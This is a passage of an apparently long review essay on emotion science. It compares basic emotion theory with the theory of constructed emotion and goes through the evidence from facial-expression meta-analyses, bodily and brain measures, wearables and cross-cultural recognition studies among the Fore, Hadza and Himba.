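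Alexithymia, a lasting difficulty identifying and describing one's own feelings, raises the same problem. *Exploring the autism and functional neurological disorder association* links it to interoception. A basic emotion theorist could say that a person with alexithymia is sad without knowing it. A constructionist could say that someone with few emotion concepts experiences exhaustion or a stomach ache where another person would experience sadness. Both explanations fit a patient who complains only of a stomach ache.

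Other mistakes are easier to judge. If someone rushes to hospital convinced that they are having a heart attack, and doctors find a healthy heart and diagnose a panic attack, that person was wrong about their heart on any theory of emotion. Claims about a person's pulse, what set it off or what they will do next can be true or false however the person categorises the moment, and only the emotion word depends on the categorisation.

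Under the theory of constructed emotion, a person's report of what they feel can still be wrong. The brain categorises in the moment, while the report comes later and can be careless or dishonest. But an observer has weaker grounds for overruling a sincere report, because the observer can't appeal to an anger that exists apart from the person's own categorisation.

### The attempt to reconcile the theories

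Van Heijst and colleagues describe the man with the clenched teeth more simply. Following the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio, they define an emotion as a regulatory response of the body that promotes survival, and a feeling as the mind's representation of the resulting bodily changes. By these definitions, the man would have had the emotion of anger before he felt it. They treat basic emotion theory as an account of emotions and constructionist theory as an account of feelings.

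Van Heijst and colleagues reached this division by sorting both theories under Tinbergen's four questions, and found that both camps had collected most of their evidence on how emotions work in the moment. They also compared the dispute to one in biology, where some researchers want to extend the standard theory of genes and natural selection by giving development and culture a larger part in evolution. They noted that this would extend the standard theory without replacing it, and hoped that the two emotion theories could complement each other in the same way.

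Barrett and colleagues rejected the division between emotion and feeling. They argued that it involves three misleading simplifications, which lead to factual errors and an oversimplified picture of evolution, and that the two theories need different methods of evaluation. The mechanism Barrett and Lida describe explains why constructionists can't accept the division. If regulating the body, preparing to act and having the experience are all one process, there is no finished emotion for a feeling to represent.

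In *Beyond right and wrong*, Van Heijst, Ploeger and Kret (2025) declined to argue about which side is correct. They kept their definitions and accepted that feeling is closely connected to emotion, but maintained that an emotion can occur without a feeling. They partly agreed with Barrett and colleagues' warning against applying human emotion categories to chimpanzees, and suggested studying movements separately from emotion words. For example, drawing back the lips seems to work as appeasement in aggressive encounters across several primate species, including humans, even though people smile with many different feelings.

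The reply doesn't answer the main objection, because defining emotion as a bodily response assumes what constructionists deny. The suggestion about movements is more promising because researchers from both camps could record what a movement does in a given setting without first agreeing on what anger is.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues in *Lisa Feldman Barrett versus Paul Ekman on facial expressions & basic emotions*, a review of Barrett's book, that the two sides disagree less than they think. Barrett attacks the idea that everyday emotion concepts match inborn programs one to one, while Ekman attacks the idea that facial expressions are pure social convention. The link between situations and expressions is real but imperfect, which refutes both ideas and lets both sides claim victory. Byrnes thinks Ekman is describing inborn behaviours, such as laughing and vomiting, that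 depend on the brainstem and hypothalamus, while Barrett is describing learned concepts stored in the cortex. He compares the confusion to an anatomy textbook that keeps changing the subject from the bones of the hand to the words different cultures have for them.

Byrnes explains well why the two camps' experiments keep supporting opposite conclusions. But his comparison with anatomy has a limit, which he acknowledges. Learning a word for part of the hand doesn't change the hand, whereas someone who has learned that people cry at funerals may cry because of it. Barrett responded that Byrnes had overstated the view she opposes, and that she also rejects weaker versions of it. Studies of laughing or vomiting won't settle the two sides' remaining disagreement about whether the clenched-teeth husband could be angry if his brain had not categorised the moment as anger.

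### Where the predictions differ

| Question | Basic emotion theory | Theory of constructed emotion |
|---|---|---|
| How do angry faces vary? | Around a prototype that is more common in anger than in other states | With the situation and the person's goal, with no prototype that holds across situations |
| What does context do to a signal? | Adjusts a meaning the signal already has | Helps to create the meaning |
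| Does each emotion have its own bodily or brain pattern? | Yes, at least in part | No; one emotion has many patterns, and one pattern can occur in many emotions |
| Do infants have emotions such as anger before they learn emotion concepts? | Yes, in a simple form | They have affect, but anger requires a concept |
| What differs between cultures? | Mostly the rules and "dialects" of expression | Possibly the emotions themselves |
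| What does learning a new emotion concept change? | How people name and manage a feeling | Possibly the feeling itself |
| Can someone be angry if their brain has not categorised the moment as anger? | Yes | No |
| When is an observer accurate? | When the judgement matches the person's state | When the judgement agrees with the person's own categorisation |

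## What faces, bodies and brains do during an emotion

In a typical production study, researchers try to make participants feel an emotion, such as anger, and record their faces. Participants then rate how angry, sad or afraid they felt, and the researchers check whether the ratings match the recorded expressions. Barrett and colleagues reviewed these studies in 2019 and judged each proposed expression by its reliability and specificity. A scowl is a reliable sign of anger if angry people usually scowl, and a specific one if people who aren't angry seldom do.

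### How researchers induce an emotion and code a face

Researchers usually pick film clips they expect to affect most people in the same way, so they mainly study the most typical instances of each emotion. This should help basic emotion theory, because typical instances ought to lie closest to the prototype. But Keltner and Cordaro object that such clips don't frighten people much.

Infants can't rate their feelings, so researchers have to infer the emotion from the situation. In one experiment, researchers gave babies a cookie, took it away and left it in sight but out of reach. The babies scowled, and the researchers interpreted the scowls as anger. Barrett and colleagues object that the babies might have been confused or generally upset, and that the experiment included no separate evidence of anger.

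Coding a face also takes a lot of work. Electrodes on the skin detect muscle contractions too slight to see, but people tolerate only a few of them. Barrett and colleagues found 123 studies that used electrodes, and nearly all recorded one to six muscles, although the face has 17 muscle groups on each side. Human coders using the Facial Action Coding System cover the whole face but must go through video frame by frame. Software is much faster, and it agreed with expert coders more than 90 percent of the time on well-lit, posed faces seen from the front. In a 2017 competition with less controlled images, its accuracy fell below 83 percent. Newer programs are probably better, but they can still misidentify a movement, which is a separate problem from interpreting what it means.

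### How often the predicted face appears

Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021), in *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?*, combined the results for happiness, sadness, anger, disgust, fear and surprise in three meta-analyses. The first included only studies that had coded the complete predicted expression, which appeared in an average of 13% of emotional episodes. The second also counted partial expressions and accepted other coding systems, and the average rose to 23%. In the third, the intensity of the emotion people reported had an average correlation of .30 with the intensity of the predicted expression. Disgust was most closely linked to its predicted expression and surprise least. Durán and Fernández-Dols concluded that the six emotions do not reliably co-occur with their predicted facial expressions.

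Witkower, Rule and Tracy (2023), in *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals*, drew the opposite conclusion from the same data. They pointed out that the association is up to 1.5 times as large as the average effect in social psychology, and larger than 76 percent of the effects in earlier meta-analyses of personality and social psychology. They also thought some exclusions had made it look smaller than it is. For example, the main analyses left out studies that compared the same person on different occasions, and didn't count amusement as happiness.

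Witkower and colleagues have good grounds for saying that faces and feelings go together, but the correlation is weak enough that Durán and Fernández-Dols also have good grounds for saying that nobody should diagnose an emotion from a face. Suppose we pick two participants at random and guess that the one with the stronger expression had the stronger feeling. If both measures follow a bell curve, a correlation of .30 makes this guess right about 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for a coin toss. A correlation of .20, which is roughly average for social psychology, would make it right 56 percent of the time. To be right 90 percent of the time, we would need a correlation of about .95.

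Neither side can say much about specificity, because most studies don't report how often people make the predicted face without the emotion. Barrett and colleagues do describe some cases where this happens. For example, people can deliberately produce a Duchenne smile, with raised cheeks and wrinkles at the corners of the eyes, when they aren't happy. They often do so to show friendliness or submission, although many researchers have treated this smile as the sign of real happiness.

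Keltner and Cordaro stress in *Debate* that emotions also show outside the face. A complete pattern of face, voice and posture may be more reliable than the face alone, but the meta-analyses didn't test this.

### Actors in 604 situations

If constructionists are right that expressions vary with the situation, researchers who use one standard scenario for each emotion will miss most of the variation. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* (Le Mau, Hoemann and colleagues, 2021) avoided this problem by using 604 photographs of actors, each responding to a different detailed scenario from the photographer Howard Schatz. In one, a biker leaves a bar just as a man in a Porsche backs into his Harley. Without seeing the faces, 839 people rated how strongly the scenarios would evoke each of 13 emotions. Three experts coded the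 faces by hand because software consistently miscoded certain movements.

The researchers scored the similarity of two faces from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical movements. They doubled the number of action units the faces shared and divided the result by the sum of the two faces' action unit counts. For example, if the proposed face for anger has four action units and an actor shows three, two of which match, the score is 2 × 2 / (4 + 3) ≈ .57. Only fear, happiness and surprise reached moderate reliability and specificity. Anger did not, even though it had the most scenarios (128).

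Le Mau and colleagues also used a program to group the scenarios by their emotion ratings, without specifying the 13 categories in advance. Of the 80 resulting groups, 34 had moderately consistent faces. One of these resembled the proposed expression for fear, and another resembled a mixture of fear and surprise. The researchers consider this evidence that expressions follow situations. But they had chosen the grouping that made the faces most consistent, and the more consistent groups mostly contained only two to four photographs. A few faces can easily look alike by chance, so the study is better evidence against the 13 prototypes than for any particular alternative.

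The actors may not have been feeling anything, and a photographer making a book may prefer unusual faces to obvious ones. But basic emotion theorists have relied on posed expressions for decades, so they can't object too strongly to acted faces.

### Six million online videos

Cowen, Keltner and colleagues (2021), in *Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide*, gave up experimental control to study expressions on a large scale. They used a neural network to label 16 kinds of facial expression in six million online videos from 144 countries, and compared them with the context of each video, such as a wedding or a sporting competition. Each kind of expression tended to occur in particular contexts, and these associations were 70 percent the same across 12 regions of the world. This similarity would be hard to explain by local custom alone.

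Barrett cautioned in a commentary in the same issue of Nature that the network had learned from human raters' judgements about faces, which do not establish what the people in the videos felt. The raters were English speakers in India, so the network applied one group's way of labelling faces to people worldwide. This is a serious limitation if the study is meant to show that expressions reveal feelings, but it matters less for the narrower finding that people make similar faces on similar occasions. That finding is also consistent with a theory in which people smile at weddings to greet guests.

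### 45,231 reactions to short films

In a later study, *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*, Cowen, Brooks and colleagues (2024) did ask people what they felt. Participants watched some of the 2,185 clips from Cowen and Keltner's 2017 study, recorded their faces with a webcam, and chose from 34 emotion words to describe their reactions. The 1,332 people who took the survey in English came mostly from North America and Europe. Only 61 participants were Japanese, but they watched an average of 274 videos each. The researchers found 21 kinds of emotional experience that people reported in both English and Japanese, and participants' facial expressions distinguished at least 12 of them.

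One person's face revealed little about how people in general felt about a video. Predictions from a single recording had a correlation with the average reported experience of .26 in the United States and .14 in Japan. When the researchers averaged the faces of many viewers, the correlations approached .70 and .80. Averaging helps because the viewers' individual peculiarities cancel out. If one recording captures a share *v* of the relevant variation in expression, the average of *N* recordings captures

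*Nv* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*v*)

Cowen and colleagues measured *v* at 14.5 percent in the United States and 3.1 percent in Japan. The other figures in this table follow from the formula.

| Recordings averaged | United States | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.5% | 3.1% |
| 10 | 63% | 24% |
| 50 | 89% | 62% |

A film studio could therefore learn a good deal about a trailer from the faces of fifty viewers, but an assistant with a webcam sees only one user. Even the correlation of .26 doesn't apply to this case, because it describes how well one person's face predicts the average viewer's experience. Cowen and colleagues say they can't determine how accurately a face predicts the person's own experience, because they don't know how reliable each person's report is. They found that about 70 percent of what expressions explained about people's reports was specific to the individual. This suggests that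 a face carries some information about the person's feelings that an average would miss, but it doesn't show how much.

The faces also did not separate some emotions that matter to an assistant. Sadness and anger fell on the same dimension, as did fear and anxiety. Cowen and colleagues count the first result against constructionists because sadness and anger should differ greatly in arousal. The result seems at least as awkward for a theory that gives the two different prototypes.

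Facial expressions differed between countries mostly in intensity. A model trained on American faces could not predict Japanese people's emotional experience, with a correlation of .01. Adjusting for how strongly people in each country usually move their faces raised the correlation to .67. Expressions of amusement, disgust and joy were more than 60 percent stronger in North America and Europe than in Japan. Software designed around American users could therefore misread an amused Japanese user as bored.

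These faces may not have been spontaneous. After people in a pilot said they had held back, the researchers told participants to "use your face expressively" and to react so that others would understand their feelings. Cowen and colleagues acknowledge that some participants may have made the faces they thought they should make. The researchers also described the faces mostly with emotion labels from human raters and a neural network, so the analysis relied largely on interpretations of the faces. They wrote that so much individual variation does not support the idea that facial movements are diagnostic of emotional states, although Cowen and several of the others worked at Hume AI, which would have benefited more from a different conclusion.

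### Spontaneous and posed faces across cultures

*Cultural differences in the production of emotional facial expressions* (2026), a systematic review of 21 articles, suggests that studies of culture may disagree partly because some examine spontaneous expressions and others posed ones. In the 15 studies of spontaneous expressions, the expressions were largely similar across cultures, though their intensity and frequency differed. American, Chinese and Japanese 11-month-olds showed no major differences in situations meant to frighten or anger them. Expressions posed on request varied more. In the five-culture study of 22 emotions, researchers counted 104 movements typical of a particular culture, such as an open-mouthed pucker for positive emotions in India.

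This is compatible with Barrett and colleagues' finding that posed faces fit the proposed prototypes better than spontaneous ones do, because faces can be similar across cultures without matching the prototypes. For example, frightened people in Osaka and Chicago might both go still and press their lips together, so their expressions would be alike but wouldn't match the wide-eyed prototype for fear. When asked to pose fear, both might widen their eyes because they know what a frightened face is supposed to look like, and then add something from their own culture.

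The evidence for universal spontaneous expressions also has a large gap. Barrett and colleagues found no study that had systematically measured facial movements during emotions in a small, remote society. Ekman photographed the Fore people of Papua New Guinea in their daily lives, but he decided which emotion each photograph showed from what he knew of the situation. The 2026 review mostly covers people in industrialised countries, who may have grown up with some of the same films and television.

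### Faces as messages to other people

In Fridlund and Crivelli's behavioural ecology view, a facial expression signals what someone wants from others or is likely to do next. A scowl signals a possible attack, and a pout signals a wish for comfort. Fridlund and Crivelli would therefore not expect faces to match feelings closely. Their view also predicts that people will make faces mainly when someone is there to see them.

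Barrett and colleagues describe two studies in which Crivelli and his colleagues tested whether happiness produces smiles in judo fighters who had just won a match. Only 8 of 55 winners in the first study and 25 of 119 in the second produced a Duchenne smile. All eight who did so in the first study were interacting with somebody at the time. Interacting with an audience predicted the smile better than self-reported happiness did. If happiness reliably produced a Duchenne smile, many more of the winners should have shown one.

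Other studies of athletes suggest the opposite. According to the 2026 review, competitors from different cultures made similar faces immediately after winning or losing, and adjusted them afterwards to fit local norms. Barrett and colleagues cite this conflict as an example of how poorly field results replicate. Researchers could help resolve the conflict by recording the same athletes continuously, from the last second of the match until they turn to the crowd, and noting who was in view.

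The behavioural ecology view also explains some ordinary behaviour better than its rivals. A quick eyebrow raise uses movements from the proposed faces for surprise and fear. But the ethologist Irenäus Eibl-Eibesfeldt saw people in various societies use it to greet someone, give thanks, flirt or say yes, while Japanese adults considered it rude as a greeting. These uses seem unlikely to share a single feeling. The view also fits the webcam study, where people on their own held back until the researchers asked them to make themselves understood.

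The main difficulty for Fridlund's view is that people make faces when they are alone. Fridlund answers that they often have an audience in mind, as when someone grimaces at a letter while imagining what they will say to its author. This is believable, but it raises the same problem as display rules, because researchers need an independent way to tell when someone is imagining an audience.

### Heart, breathing and skin

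People have less control over their heart rate than over their faces, which is one reason to look for distinct emotions in the body. *Emotion Fingerprints or Emotion Populations?* (Siegel, Sands and colleagues, 2018) combined 202 laboratory studies of the autonomic nervous system, which regulates the heart, breathing and sweat glands. Each study measured healthy adults at rest and again while something made them angry, afraid, disgusted, happy or sad, or left them in a neutral state. If each emotion has a bodily "fingerprint", its changes from rest should be similar across studies and different from those of other emotions.

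The data were sufficient to interpret 35 combinations of emotion and bodily measure, and 22 of these showed a clear average change from rest. However, in 16 of the 35, at least 30 percent of the variation between results came from something other than chance differences between samples. Barrett and colleagues note that blood pressure can rise, fall or stay the same during anger.

The averages didn't separate the emotions well either. Fear raised heart rate, systolic blood pressure, breathing rate and the number of brief bursts of sweating. Anger raised all four, along with diastolic blood pressure and the amount of blood the heart pumps. An observer who saw only the changes typical of fear could not rule out anger.

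Robert Levenson and others who think each emotion has its own bodily fingerprint argue that laboratory methods are often too weak to reveal it. Siegel and colleagues found that the method of inducing the emotion, such as films or mental imagery, explained little of the variation. They also estimated that if journals had been much readier to publish positive results, correcting for this bias would shrink the average effect by 53 percent for sadness and 44 percent for happiness.

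Siegel's team, which included Barrett, acknowledges an important gap in the evidence for their own view. Very few of the studies deliberately varied the situation, which a test of the constructionist prediction would require. The meta-analysis shows that the body's response to anger differs a great deal between studies, but not that the differences are useful to the angry person.

There is also some evidence for more orderly bodily patterns. In *Dynamic autonomic nervous system states arise during emotions*, healthy older adults watched clips meant to evoke five emotions. The researchers looked for recurring bodily states in the recordings, regardless of which clip was playing, and the states still occurred more often during some clips than others. But every participant saw the clips in the same order, so the researchers could not rule out effects of order or tiredness.

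### What a brain pattern shows

For decades neuroscientists looked for a separate brain region for each emotion, such as the amygdala for fear and the insula for disgust. *A Bayesian Model of Category-Specific Emotional Brain Responses* (Wager et al., 2015) describes that search as a failure. Both regions are involved in these emotions, but neither is necessary or sufficient for them. Earlier meta-analyses had disagreed about how well brain activity distinguishes emotions. Vytal and Hamann (2010) reported distinguishable patterns of activity for basic emotions, while Lindquist and colleagues (2012) found little evidence that emotions had their own locations.

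Wager and colleagues trained a statistical model on patterns across the whole brain from 148 imaging studies. The model correctly identified which of five emotions a study had examined 66 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing. The patterns involved networks that also serve attention, memory and other general functions.

Basic emotion theorists can reasonably ask how a program could tell fear from anger so often if the two had no distinct patterns. Constructionists reply that the program needs only an average difference. Suppose that in one study a third of angry people show extra activity in area A, a third in area B and a third in area C, while sad people show it in area D. The average for anger then has a modest increase in all three areas. A new angry person with extra activity only in A is closer to that average than to the one for sadness, so the program classifies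 the person correctly, even though nobody in the study had the average pattern. Siegel and colleagues also point out that a program can classify a case correctly even if it has none of the changes in the pattern.

*Comparing supervised and unsupervised approaches to emotion categorization in the human brain* raises a second objection. Researchers typically decide on the emotion categories in advance, choose films or music that separate them as clearly as possible, and train a classifier with the category names. Such a classifier can find a difference between the categories, but it can't show that someone without the names would have divided the data the same way. Siegel and colleagues used a program to group their autonomic data without labels. The groups scored about .07 on a scale where 0 means no overlap with the emotion categories and 1 means a perfect match.

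A classifier might also distinguish the films without detecting any emotion, for example if the frightening clips are darker and louder than the sad ones. This is less of a worry for Wager and colleagues' model, which had to work across studies that used different materials. The problem of replication is harder to dismiss. Siegel and colleagues describe two experiments that used the same music and films and recorded the same kinds of bodily changes. Each produced a pattern that separated the emotions, but the two patterns did not match. To be convincing, a fingerprint found in one laboratory would have to identify anger, without any adjustment, in new people whom another laboratory had angered in a different way.

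### What a wearable can tell

A wristband that measures pulse, sweating and movement collects less information than the laboratories did. If the driver's watch displayed "fear" when the van swerved, the label would go beyond what its sensors had measured, since a racing heart can also come from excitement or illness.

Bodily responses during emotion may also be less consistent in everyday life than in the laboratory. *Context-aware experience sampling reveals the scale of variation in affective experience* reports a study in which people wore sensors during their normal day and were asked what they were feeling whenever their heart activity changed markedly while they were still. Some bodily patterns recurred within each person, and some broad ones recurred across people, but the number of patterns and the emotion words that went with them differed from person to person.

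Wearables can still be useful despite these results. A device that has recorded its wearer's usual range can detect a change, use movement data to help rule out exercise, and then prompt the wearer to report what is going on. After several months of one person's answers, it might predict that person's feelings fairly well in familiar situations. Both theories allow for this, though constructionists would expect the predictions to get worse when the wearer changes jobs or has a baby.

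Anyone considering a product marketed as recognising specific emotions should ask whether the company tested it on new people going about their lives, comparing its output with what they said they felt at the time, and how often it reported anger in people who weren't angry. Neither can be learned from an accuracy figure based on volunteers watching film clips. A developer who connects a wearable to an assistant would likewise do better to pass on "heart rate up by 20 beats, no movement" than "user is angry", because the assistant can combine the reading with what the user has typed and isn't misled about how little the device measured.

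## What people across cultures see in a face

Angry people often don't scowl, but observers might still agree that a scowl looks angry. Basic emotion theorists have relied heavily on such agreement. They reason that if facial expressions evolved as signals, the ability to read them must have evolved too, and people everywhere should see the same emotion in the same face. Psychologists have tested this since the 1960s, and their results depend greatly on how much help participants get.

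### The Fore of New Guinea

Ekman, Richard Sorenson and Wallace Friesen published the first of the well-known studies in 1969. They collected photographs of posed faces, kept those whose muscle movements met their criteria for an emotion, and asked people to choose a word for each face from a short list. Penn State's *Basic Emotion Theory and Social Constructivist Theory*, a textbook chapter, reproduces the percentages of people who chose the expected word. The Fore of Papua New Guinea and the Sadong of Borneo had much less exposure to other cultures than the other participants. The Fore answered in either Pidgin or their own language.

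| Posed emotion | United States | Brazil | Japan | Fore (Pidgin / Fore) | Sadong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 97 | 97 | 87 | 99 / 82 | 92 |
| Surprise | 91 | 82 | 87 | 38 / 45 | 36 |
| Fear | 88 | 77 | 71 | 46 / 54 | 40 |
| Disgust | 82 | 86 | 82 | 29 / 44 | most often called sad (26) |
| Sadness | 73 | 82 | 74 | 55 / most often called angry (56) | 52 |
| Anger | 69 | 82 | 63 | 56 / 50 | 64 |

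The expected word was the most popular in all but two cases: the Sadong most often called the disgusted face sad, and the Fore who answered in their own language most often called the sad face angry. Among the Fore and the Sadong, the expected word often fell short of a majority. Accounts also differ on what the participants did. *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers* (Gendron, Hoemann and colleagues, 2020) points out that Sorenson later published Sadong results with the same sample size and the same pattern of errors, but described a task in which people supplied their own words. Ekman has said he didn't use that task. The difference matters because it is much more impressive for half of a group to think of the same emotion unprompted than to pick it from a list.

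Ekman went to New Guinea in 1967 because people in literate countries might have learned the expressions from each other or from television. *Facial Expressions* (Ekman, 1999) reports that most of the Fore he studied had seen few or no outsiders and had never seen a photograph or a film. They had no written language, and reading a list of words aloud repeatedly was tedious, so he borrowed a method from research on young children. A translator read a short story aloud, and the participant pointed to the face that fitted it. To find stories that suited Fore life, Ekman had first asked people to make one up for each photograph. In the fear story, someone is alone in a house without a weapon while a wild pig stands in the doorway.

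Ekman and Friesen published the results in 1971. Adults usually chose from three photographs, so a guess would have been right a third of the time. Between 26 and 92 adults judged each set, and the percentage who chose the expected face varied with the wrong faces shown beside it. It was 86 to 100 percent for happiness, 82 to 87 for anger, 77 to 89 for disgust, 69 to 87 for sadness and 65 to 71 for surprise. For fear it was 64 to 87 percent when neither wrong face showed surprise, but 28 to 52 percent when one did. Children chose the expected face 76 to 100 percent of the time. They seemed to do better than adults, according to Penn State's chapter, but they chose from only two photographs, and none of their fear sets included a surprised face.

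Some of the stories also let people answer without recognising an emotion. In one version of the disgust story, a person is looking at something that smells bad. Anyone who has seen people wrinkle their noses at a smell could choose the right photograph.

The anthropologist Karl Heider and the psychologist Eleanor Rosch wanted to prove Ekman wrong. They repeated his experiment with the Dani of West Irian, who didn't have words for all six emotions, and got nearly identical results. Their study is Ekman's best answer to the suspicion that he had led his participants, because it makes it unlikely that the experimenters' expectations produced the agreement. It doesn't rule out faults in the method, which Heider had learned from Ekman.

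### Russell's objections and Ekman's replies

In 1994 James Russell argued that the design of such studies raised agreement, and *Moving on from the Basic Emotion Theory of Facial Expressions* (Russell, 2015) repeats the argument. Participants had to choose from words the experimenters supplied. The faces were posed, exaggerated and still, with no voice, body or situation. Each participant usually judged all the emotions, and so could compare one face with another. Russell doesn't think any of these faults is fatal alone, but thinks they together favour the expected result.

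These faults can combine, as when people answer by elimination. Suppose Ana sees six photographs of faces, each showing a different emotion, and has six words to choose from. She recognises happiness, sadness, anger, disgust and surprise. She doesn't recognise the last expression, but "fear" is the only word she hasn't used, so she picks it and the experimenter marks her correct. If everyone in the study did this, agreement on the fear face would be 100 percent even though nobody had recognised it.

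The fewer faces people recognise, the less elimination helps them match each remaining face. If someone recognises *k* of the six faces and assigns the remaining words at random, using each once, the chance of matching each unrecognised face correctly is 1 / (6 − *k*).

| Faces recognised | Correct on each other face, guessing from all six words | Correct on each other face, using each word once |
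|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17% | 17% |
| 3 | 17% | 33% |
| 4 | 17% | 50% |
| 5 | 17% | 100% |

Elimination therefore can't produce agreement among people who recognise none of the expressions, and Russell accepts that it could explain high scores for only some emotion words. But people do use it. In experiments by Russell and his colleagues, children and adults first matched several standard faces to standard words, then chose the non-word "pax" for the emotion on an unfamiliar face.

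Ekman replied that if emotion words had nothing to do with the faces, people choosing among them would have disagreed, as they would if offered nonsense syllables. That is true, but Russell never claimed that people choose at random. Someone who could see only whether a face was pleasant or unpleasant, and calm or excited, would also do better than chance, because emotion words carry that information too.

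Studies that let people choose their own words are a stronger reply. Carroll Izard ran one in Britain, France, Greece and the United States, and Ekman (1993) says agreement survived "for most emotions". Russell himself ran one with Canadians, Greeks and Japanese. The expected emotion was the most frequent answer in 17 of 18 cases, and in the other case the Japanese called the fear face surprised. Ekman admits that Izard gave little information about how he sorted people's words into categories. This matters because agreement on anger could change considerably depending on whether "upset" counts as anger.

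Researchers have also given participants more freedom in how they answer. *The Forced-Choice Paradigm and the Perception of Facial Expressions* reports that agreement stayed above chance when participants could answer that none of the words was correct, and that participants chose this answer for an unfamiliar expression. In a ten-culture study in 1987, Ekman and his colleagues had people rate how strongly each of seven emotions was present in a face, and the expected emotion still got the highest rating. So forced choice probably exaggerates agreement in industrialised countries without creating it. These experiments can't show whether people with little exposure to Western media would agree as well.

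### Sorting and naming faces without a list

In 2014, Maria Gendron, Lisa Feldman Barrett and two colleagues published a test that used no words. Himba participants in Namibia and Americans sorted 36 photographs into piles of similar faces. Popular Science's *Facial Expressions Aren’t As Universal As Scientists Have Thought* describes the photographs as showing three men and three women, all African American, posing happiness, sadness, anger, fear, disgust and a neutral face.

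According to Penn State's chapter, the Himba and the Americans both made one pile of smiling faces and another of wide-eyed ones. The Himba put scowls, frowns and wrinkled noses together. The Americans made separate piles for scowls and neutral faces, but not for pouts or wrinkled noses. This suggests that the six categories aren't obvious even to Americans.

The Hadza of northern Tanzania seemed an especially good test. At the time of the study they lived in small, mobile camps and got most of their food by hunting and gathering, in a landscape that may resemble the one where human expressions evolved. But they are a modern people, and some had been to school and spoke Swahili. Gendron and colleagues first asked 43 Hadza adults and 45 Americans what the person in each photograph was feeling. The Americans gave the expected word 73 percent of the time and the Hadza 24 percent.

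| Face | Expected word | Americans | Hadza | Other common Hadza answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smile | happy | 78% | 44% | laughing or smiling, 58% |
| Scowl | angry | 69% | 67% | grumbling or sulking, 24% |
| Pout | sad | 76% | 12% | crying, 42%; angry, 26% |
| Wide eyes | surprised | 76% | 15% | happy, 15%; angry, 12% |
| Wide-eyed gasp | afraid | 67% | 7% | angry, 21% |
| Wrinkled nose | disgusted | 69% | 0% | angry, 17%; crying, 17% |

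The Hadza often described what the person was doing, which the Americans rarely did, and this complicates the comparison. Someone who says that a pouting person is crying has understood something about the face, but the answer counts as a miss in the headline figure of 24 percent. Matches for anger may instead overstate agreement, because the Hadza applied their word for anger to scowls about as often as Americans did, but also to pouts, gasps and wrinkled noses. Gendron and colleagues found only 21 clear terms for mental states in a dictionary of the Hadza language, so people may have used one word for several states.

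In the second experiment, participants heard a short story that named an emotion and then chose between two faces. When one face was pleasant and the other unpleasant, the Hadza chose the expected face 77 to 80 percent of the time. When both were unpleasant and highly activated, such as a scowl and a gasp, they chose it 64 percent of the time, compared with 87 percent for Americans. Guessing would give 50 percent. Hadza participants with no schooling and little Swahili did better than chance only on fear, at 65 percent. These results suggest that people share an ability to tell pleasant faces from unpleasant ones, but that much of the ability to make finer distinctions is learned.

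In research in the Trobriand Islands, off Papua New Guinea, islanders took the wide-eyed gasp as a threat, while Spaniards thought the person would run away scared, Russell told Discover. This is more troubling for basic emotion theory than low agreement, because it comes close to a result that Ekman said in 1999 would count against him: a face that most people in one culture read as anger and most people in another read as fear. He wrote that this had never happened in the 21 literate countries with suitable data. Ekman responded in Discover that emotions have distinct brain circuits and that babies make disgusted faces at birth, but neither point explains why the two groups read the same gasp so differently.

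Trobrianders also judged five of Ekman's photographs of spontaneous expressions among the Fore. *Recognizing Spontaneous Facial Expressions of Emotion in a Small-Scale Society* reports that when 32 teenagers used their own words, between 0 and 16 percent agreed with Ekman's label, depending on the face. Among 24 slightly younger participants who chose from a short list, 13 to 38 percent agreed. Since Ekman had inferred the emotions from the situations, either he or the Trobrianders may have misread the Fore.

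### Above-chance agreement and the voice

Even the Hadza study gives defenders of universality some support. The Hadza beat chance on the hardest pairs of faces. The comparison with Americans also favored the Americans, because Gendron and colleagues used only photographs that at least 75 percent of an American sample had read as intended. A fairer test would also have included faces posed by Hadza that other Hadza found easy to read. Ekman did something similar in New Guinea when he filmed Fore people acting out his stories. Americans who watched the films could identify the emotions, although they confused fear with surprise.

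The wider evidence from small-scale societies is mixed. Gendron et al. (2018) count three papers before 2008 that formally tested the six emotions in such societies, all of which restricted participants' choice of answers. Of the eleven studies since then, four favoured universality, and three of those also restricted the choice of answers. Gendron et al. interpret the newer research as evidence of diversity. They are constructionists, but Ekman is no more neutral, as he concedes in his own review.

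Evidence from the voice is harder for critics to dismiss. Keltner and Cordaro complain in *Debate* that early research focused on faces partly because still photographs were the available technology. Disa Sauter's group has since tested Himba listeners with nonverbal sounds, and Cordaro's group has tested the voice in another small-scale society. According to Gendron and colleagues' survey, both groups controlled for valence, so listeners couldn't succeed just by telling pleasant sounds from unpleasant ones. But they didn't control for arousal, so listeners could still have told a scream from a sob by how activated it sounded. Gendron and colleagues also note from an earlier experiment that restricted choices can make even invented emotion categories and contrived sounds look universal.

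### Do people read their own culture better?

In 2002 Hillary Elfenbein and Nalini Ambady combined the results of many studies and argued for a position between the two camps. People recognised emotions from other cultures at better than chance, but did better with people from their own national, ethnic or regional group. Elfenbein and Ambady called this an in-group advantage.

Keltner and his colleagues suggest one explanation, which is that expressions have dialects. *Vocal communication across cultures* describes how small differences in style could build up among people who interact with each other, making their signals harder for outsiders to read. These differences presumably have limits, since it is hard to imagine a society in which a frown serves as a smile.

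Matsumoto (2002) objected that many of the studies could not reveal an in-group advantage because of their design. Suppose Dutch and Chinese participants judge the same Dutch faces and the Dutch score higher. They may be better at reading Dutch people, or they may be better at this kind of test. To tell these explanations apart, researchers need both groups to judge both Dutch and Chinese faces.

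### Posed and spontaneous expressions

A recent study met that requirement and addressed Russell's complaint about posed faces. For *Emotions Are Perceived Differently From Posed and Spontaneous Facial Expressions*, Cong, Yurdum and colleagues (2025) filmed 40 Dutch and 39 Chinese people. Each person first described events in which they had felt anger, disgust, fear, sadness, joy, pride, compassion and love, and rated how strongly they felt each emotion while remembering the event. They then posed each emotion, without speaking, as they would show it to someone they knew. Finally, they picked the few seconds of footage that best represented each expression.

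Across three experiments, 2,408 people watched silent clips from a collection of 1,244 and chose one of eight emotions for each, so guessing would be right 12.5 percent of the time. In the first two experiments, when participants judged people from their own country, the Dutch correctly identified 32 percent of posed expressions and the Chinese 40 percent. Both groups correctly identified only 19 percent of spontaneous expressions.

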